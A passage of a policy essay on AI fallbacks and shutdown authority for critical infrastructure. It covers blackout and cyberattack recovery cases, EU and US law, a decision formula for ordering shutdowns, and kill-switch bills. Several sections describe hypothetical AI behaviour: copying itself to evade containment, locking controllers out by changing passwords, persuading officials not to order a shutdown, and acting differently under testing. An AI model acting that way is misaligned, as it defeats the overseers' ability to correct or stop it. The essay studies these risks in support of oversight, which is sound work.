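The high-voltage grid was back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 15 and a half in Spain. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, but e-distribución's figures suggest that some customers waited more than 22. The grid in the southern part of e-distribución's area collapsed again during the restart and had to be brought back from zero. Some substations had also lost their remote connections, so technicians had to go there. About 840 people carried out some 25,500 operations.

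These times are a reasonable guide to how long a restart would take if an AI failure, or a clumsy attempt to stop an AI, blacked out a whole country. It could take longer if the country had no working neighbours to help it, or if staff had to check their control software for tampering before using it. The restart plan also must not rely on AI in a distant data centre. Even if its generators kept it running, the telephone and internet networks between it and the control room could fail when their batteries ran out.

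### Working by hand in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

Operators have occasionally had to work without their digital systems for much longer. On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors within 30 minutes and cut power to more than 225,000 people, according to Claims Journal (2016). SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that 30 of one company's substations were disconnected for three hours.

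The companies' control software was still infected, so they could not safely use it to restore the power. Instead, they sent staff to the substations to switch the equipment from automatic to manual and close the circuit breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. More than two months later, the affected sites were still running under constraints.

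Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2019. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Hydro disconnected its plants from one another to stop the damage from spreading, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

In the meantime, employees worked from printed orders and ran machines by hand, and some plants brought back retired workers who remembered how. Other production lines had to stop. A week after the attack, most of the division that shapes aluminium into parts was running at 70% to 80% of normal, but its building-products unit was almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated the attack's cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 million to 650 million kroner, roughly $65 million to $75 million.

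Neither case involved AI, but both are good evidence about fallback operation because the operators had no notice and had to keep going under real conditions. The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly because circuit breakers are physical switches that people can close. Hydro's results varied because only some of its machines could run without data from its computers.

### How years of AI could make this harder

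SANS praised the Ukrainian staff but warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems the same way. AI could increase that reliance. Hydro could call on retired workers because its plants had used manual methods within those workers' lifetimes. Twenty years after a plant hands its controls to AI, there may be no retired workers left who know the manual methods. Working staff can lose skills too, though the evidence from colonoscopy is uncertain.

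The equipment also changes. A company that buys new pumps may see no reason to pay for a hand control that nobody has used for years. AI may let a grid operator run power lines closer to their limits by predicting their temperature and reacting quickly. Without the AI, the operator has to send less power through the same lines. If demand has grown to use the extra capacity, some customers will lose power.

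The number of devices adds to the problem. An operator can telephone twenty large power stations and ask them to change their output, but can't do this with a million homes that have batteries and solar panels. If an AI coordinates those devices, engineers have to install an automatic fallback beforehand, such as a rule that makes each battery respond to the local frequency.

Companies can avoid most of this by using AI to run realistic training exercises and by keeping the conventional software it replaces. The danger is greatest when a company redesigns a service so that it can't function without AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND in July, Jackson (2026) expects failures in such a service to be extremely difficult to deal with.

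### What a workable fallback needs

Engineers have to be able to disconnect the AI without disconnecting everything else. If the AI, the alarms and the staff's telephones share one network, shutting down that network leaves staff unable to monitor the equipment or talk to one another, much as Rogers' engineers found in 2022. Safety equipment should have its own sensors and wiring. Jackson points out that it is hard to pick out one customer's misbehaving AI in a data centre, and recommends that operators develop ways to find and stop it without shutting down the whole building.

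Manual controls need maintenance, since a valve that nobody has turned for ten years may not turn in an emergency. Staff need to practise using the controls regularly during ordinary work. The company also needs enough trained people for several weeks of shifts, as well as spare capacity such as reserve power stations, full reservoirs or stocks of medicine. Spare capacity gives people time to think, which matters because they work more slowly than the AI did.

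A company can sometimes replace its AI with one from a second supplier that uses a different model and data centre, so that people don't have to do the AI's work. But an order to suspend service could cover both suppliers, so the company still needs a way to do the work without any outside model.

Drills are the only reliable way to find out whether these fallbacks work. Digital Substation, an engineering publication, says it is critical to test black starts every three years, or after significant changes to voltage controls or protection. Portugal's first attempts at a black start failed, which is a good reason to run such tests. A drill for losing AI should last at least a full shift and run under the service's normal load. An hour's exercise on a quiet night wouldn't reveal that staff can't keep up or that nobody on duty knows the old software.

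### The case for resilience and its cost

Jackson bases his case for paying for these measures on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. AI makes such systems more complex and faster, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal even if developers try to prevent them. He concludes that countries and companies should compete for the benefits left after subtracting the costs of accidents. A country or company that adopts AI later but handles its failures better could eventually overtake the leader.

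Jackson illustrates this with two imaginary competitors. The runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner but loses 5% less to accidents. If the benefits of AI only slightly exceed its costs, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. The arithmetic is sound, but he chose the 5% for illustration, and the example doesn't separately count what the runner-up spends on resilience.

The main objection to fallbacks is their cost. Jackson accepts that they may be less efficient to run and have "real costs to maintain alongside AI automation". In every year without an accident, a company that pays for them may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

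Whether a fallback is worth buying depends on how likely the company is to need it. Suppose it costs $2 million a year and would cut the total loss from an AI failure from $50 million to $10 million. That saves $40 million per failure, so the fallback pays for itself if the chance of a failure is above 5% a year (2 ÷ 40). But if customers would bear $30 million of the avoided loss, the company itself saves only $10 million, and the purchase pays off for the company only if the chance is above 20% a year (2 ÷ 10).

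The company may therefore reject a fallback that would benefit society as a whole. Connections between companies make this worse, because a careful company can still suffer when a careless supplier fails. Jackson draws on research done after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which found that businesses may decline to invest in protection if they expect others not to. He suggests that businesses form coalitions to share the burden, that clear liability and insurance rules reward precautions, and that governments coordinate the effort.

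The objection is therefore strongest against requiring every business to keep a full manual alternative. It is weaker for power, water and hospitals, where the public would bear most of the loss. Even there, a fallback doesn't have to match normal service. A water company that can supply drinking water to every home at low pressure gets most of the protection, and this costs much less than a second complete control system.

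### European rules on stopping high-risk AI

Laws can make companies pay for fallbacks that they wouldn't otherwise buy, but the main laws on AI in infrastructure only partly do so. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to ignore or reverse the AI's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

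For critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example the Act gives is a system that monitors water pressure. An AI that only forecasts electricity demand may fall outside the definition, even though operators rely on it. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

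These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Besides a stop button, a grid operator needs a way to keep the electricity flowing once the AI is off. The AI Act requires the AI to stop safely, but does not generally require the operator to maintain supply afterwards. Two other EU laws come closer. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators of essential services to plan for business continuity and disaster recovery, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive includes finding alternative suppliers among the measures operators must take. Neither specifically requires them to practise working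 without AI.

### Montana's missing shutdown rule

The US state of Montana considered a more direct rule. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Each year, operators would also have had to test a plan for continuing without the AI, including a fallback.

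Legislators removed both duties before they passed the bill. The enacted *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025) requires the operator only to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. Descriptions of the Act as a law requiring shutdown controls are therefore out of date. Its main purpose is to limit the government's power to restrict private computing.

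The final text also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment, so it probably wouldn't cover the forecasting system in the grid example. It might still cover an AI that dispatched power stations.

One of the frameworks the Act names, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI that performs badly. An operator that followed it closely would do roughly what the original rule required. But the Act tells operators only to consider the guidance, so a power company in Montana could comply without ever testing whether it can run without its AI.

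## Who can order a shutdown, and when they would

A working fallback makes turning off an AI system less disruptive, but someone still has to decide that the danger justifies the disruption. Whoever decides will probably not know how serious the threat is or whether a shutdown would end it.

### The decision as a calculation

Let p be the chance that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the loss that a successful shutdown would avert, and C the loss that the shutdown itself would cause. Ordering a shutdown reduces the expected loss if p × s × L is greater than C. The threshold for p is therefore C ÷ (s × L).

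Invented numbers show how far the threshold can move. Suppose L is 1,000, in billions of dollars or any other unit.

| Situation | C | s | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few services depend on the system, and it runs at known sites | 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Many services depend on it | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Many services depend on it, and copies have spread | 100 | 0.1 | 100% |

Dependence raises C and dispersal lowers s, which together raise the threshold fiftyfold in this example. In the last row, a shutdown would break even only if the threat were certain, so officials would need a less disruptive measure or one that reached more copies.

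Dependence also delays action, because a higher threshold requires more evidence, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile the system may spread, which raises the threshold again. Suppose C is 100. On the first day, p is 10% and s is 0.5, so the expected benefit of a shutdown is 50. By the fourth day, p has risen to 30% but s has fallen to 0.3, so the benefit is 90. By the seventh day, they are 60% and 0.1, and the benefit is 60. The benefit never reaches 100, so a shutdown is never worthwhile, even once the threat is more likely than not. If C were 10, a shutdown would have been worthwhile on the first day.

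The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose C is 10, and the developer would bear all of C but only 1% of L. Even if the threat were certain and s were 0.5, the developer would give up 10 to save 5. Vermeer's argument about liability applies here, since a company that had to pay for the damage would bear a larger share of L.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for losses a society can recover from, but not for human extinction or a permanent loss of control, after which nobody could correct the mistake. Giving such outcomes a much larger L doesn't fully solve the problem, because with L at 1,000,000 the threshold in the table's last row falls from 100% to 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell a threat that is 0.1% likely from one that is 0.01% likely.

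A shutdown can do irreversible harm too, for example if patients die when a hospital loses its systems. But people can usually turn the AI back on, whereas they may never recover every copy of a model that has escaped. This is a reason to act somewhat earlier than the formula implies.

Waiting also has a value that the formula omits. Suppose p is 30%, s is 0.5 and C is 100, so acting at once yields an average gain of 50. If one more day would settle whether the threat is real and s would fall only to 0.4, waiting yields 30% × (400 − 100) = 90, because officials would order a shutdown only if the threat were real. If s would fall to 0.2, waiting yields only 30. Acting and waiting yield the same gain if s would fall to about 0.27, assuming the AI does no damage during the day. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a system confined to machines its developer controls than for one that is copying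 itself.

A short pause often avoids this choice. It does much less harm than a long shutdown, so weaker evidence can justify it, and investigators can use the time to find out whether the threat is real.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The players in four exercises run by Smith and colleagues had to make this kind of decision with almost none of the numbers. RAND published the results in October 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players did not know at first who was responsible. By the time they learned it was AI agents, the agents were taking control of factories.

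The players' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, which might include China, and China's immediate help to lock down networks against a rogue AI. A government can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess could rule out the response that would have worked.

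Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players were less sure about larger shutdowns. In every exercise, they doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic harm their own emergency measures would cause. In the formula's terms, they didn't know s or C, and because they were uncertain about the attacker, they didn't know p either. They still favoured more aggressive action because they feared further attacks.

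They also disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The two groups that discussed this question did not settle it.

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between exercises, so the results are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what a government would do.

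### When a suspicion becomes an emergency

Three months earlier, another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differed in how they passed problems to people with more authority. Without an agreed threshold, someone has to choose one during the crisis, when the system's owner and users have the most to lose. OpenAI adopted its own fixed rule for pausing runs only after the July 2026 attack.

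Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and to prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also say governments should consider making companies report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and keep track of computing resources.

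These measures would improve p by providing better evidence and s by speeding up the response. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They add that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### Who holds the authority now

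A developer can shut down its own models without asking anyone. A cloud company can disconnect a customer that breaks its terms, and a court can order either to act if someone brings a suitable case. No federal law specifically allows an American official to order a dangerous AI system shut down, but the Commerce Department achieved a similar result in June 2026 by using export controls against Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for using it.

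A president might also try to use the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It is unclear whether that would cover a data centre. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal would not stop copies elsewhere.

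A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't give state officials the power to shut down a model. The law sets very high thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

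### Three American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill by John Kennedy, would require a switch but leave its use to the company, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that did not require a switch. He used it to direct state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by mid-November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

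| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies offering a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in a year | Companies selling an "advanced" model in the United States | Developers of large AI systems |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | The company | The company, or the state if the company refuses to act |
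| What triggers action | Listed kinds of loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The company's judgement | An emergency, which the legislature would have to define |
| How compliance is tested | Audits, operating data and on-site inspections | No test reported | Developers demonstrate that they can shut models down; independent bodies verify their plans |
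| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate | Awaiting legislation |

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the House bill would let officials order a company to act but would not give them access to its servers. The company would have to carry out the order and preserve the weights and records. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials could start by limiting access, reducing computing power or disabling one ability. The company might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would keep C down.

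The choice of triggers affects how soon officials could act. Two of the bill's triggers are ten deaths and $100 million in damage, and an AI may have spread by the time it has done that much harm. Other triggers could come earlier, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining access to its own weights without permission. But Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action the developer didn't intend. That could describe many minor faults, so the decision to order a shutdown would depend heavily on officials' judgement.

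The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors present it as a response to that attack. The bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for two and a half days. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make its owner obey.

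Kennedy's approach leaves the decision with the people who know the system best and can act fastest, but who would also lose revenue from a shutdown. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected that a broad requirement might cover medical software and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought it would cause delay.

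Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement in 2024. His experts reported on 18 November, and their plan would let the state order an immediate shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

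Under these recommendations, the switch would be only as reliable as the people who test it. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The experts suggest the state consider assigning auditors itself. Organising those auditors will take time, because the state has until May 2027 to publish criteria for independent verifiers and until December 2027 to complete key work on its register of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

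None of the three proposals had become law by late November 2026. California's legislators were due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had said he would work with them on the recommendations starting in January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before its term ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

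Other members of Congress had competing plans. An outline of the SAFE AI Act, published on 19 November, included emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a rule overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal law with such a rule could cancel California's powers before anyone used them.

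### Misuse, attack, reach and false alarms

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says a federal shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion in time. A government could, for instance, punish a company it disliked by calling its model dangerous. But the June order shows that Washington can already switch off a model by stretching a law written for something else. A shutdown would be easier to challenge in court under a statute that defined the triggers and required orders to be proportionate. The House bill only requires the Secretary to consult the other officials, and requiring their agreement would be a stronger safeguard.

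Thierer also thinks companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. That is a reason to test the switch under realistic conditions, because otherwise a company could comply by submitting an untested plan.

Criminals or a foreign state could also take over a switch and use it to shut down services. Slashdot raised this risk in 2024 about chips that need a regulator's licence to run. The House bill avoids creating a central switch, so an attacker would have to break into each company or forge an order. Companies could guard against forgery by confirming each order through a separate channel. The AI might also disable the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that locks its controllers out by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those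 passwords would be useless, but an engineer could still cut the power by hand.

No American law, including the House bill, can reach every system. The bill doesn't cover someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and earns nothing from it. American officials may also be unable to reach a model on servers abroad. American law could still cover the leading commercial systems, which are likely to be the most capable and have the most users. For the rest, officials would need the cooperation of cloud companies and other governments.

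False alarms are the hardest problem to legislate for, because real emergencies should be rare. Suppose monitoring raises one false alarm a month and a real emergency occurs once in ten years. Only one alarm in 121 is real, so p is about 0.8% when an alarm sounds. That is below even the 2% threshold in the first row of the table, so officials who followed the formula would ignore every alarm, including the real one. If a brief pause cost 1 instead of 10 and worked as well, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the same officials would pause at each alarm. The House bill's graduated orders therefore make sense, provided officials use the mild ones early.

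### People who could be persuaded not to act

An official who has the authority and the evidence to order a shutdown may still be talked out of it, possibly by the AI itself. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

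The study measured how well AI persuades people, not whether a system would try to prevent its own shutdown. Giving to charity is also very different from ignoring a security alert, because officials can read the logs, consult colleagues and refuse to talk to the system. But they may want to talk to it. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to understand the rogue AI's motives and find a way to communicate with it, which would have given it a chance to persuade them.

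An AI might be able to prevent a shutdown by persuading just one official. If three officials must all approve a shutdown and each has an independent 20% chance of being talked out of it, there is a 49% chance that at least one will refuse. If any one of them can order it, the AI has to persuade all three, and its chance of success falls below 1%. Letting one person act alone would produce more false alarms, so it suits a short pause better than a long shutdown. Deciding in advance which events trigger a shutdown would also help, because the AI would then have to convince people that an event hadn't happened, rather than that it didn't matter.

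A rogue AI system, or a person using an ordinary one, might also persuade officials to shut down a harmless model that defenders need.

Most of the pressure against a shutdown would probably come from people, such as customers who want their service back and investors who point to the losses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. But those voters could support the requirement without losing any service, and they might feel differently if a shutdown disabled their bank's app.

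### Telling other governments

A country that disconnects networks or attacks an AI abroad needs to tell other governments what it is doing, or they might think it is attacking them. It may also need them to remove copies of the AI in their territory. In all four RAND exercises, players thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and said a back channel set up beforehand would help. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, and warning a rival would reveal that the United States was vulnerable.

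On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names matter little if both sides agree on what to report and who will answer.

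The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it can't make either government believe a warning or act on it. If American officials said that a rogue AI was running in a Chinese data centre, their Chinese counterparts might suspect a pretext for sabotage. Technical evidence in an agreed format and earlier, accurate reports of smaller incidents would each make the warning more credible. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and the developer may not yet have recognised the system as its own, as happened in July 2026.
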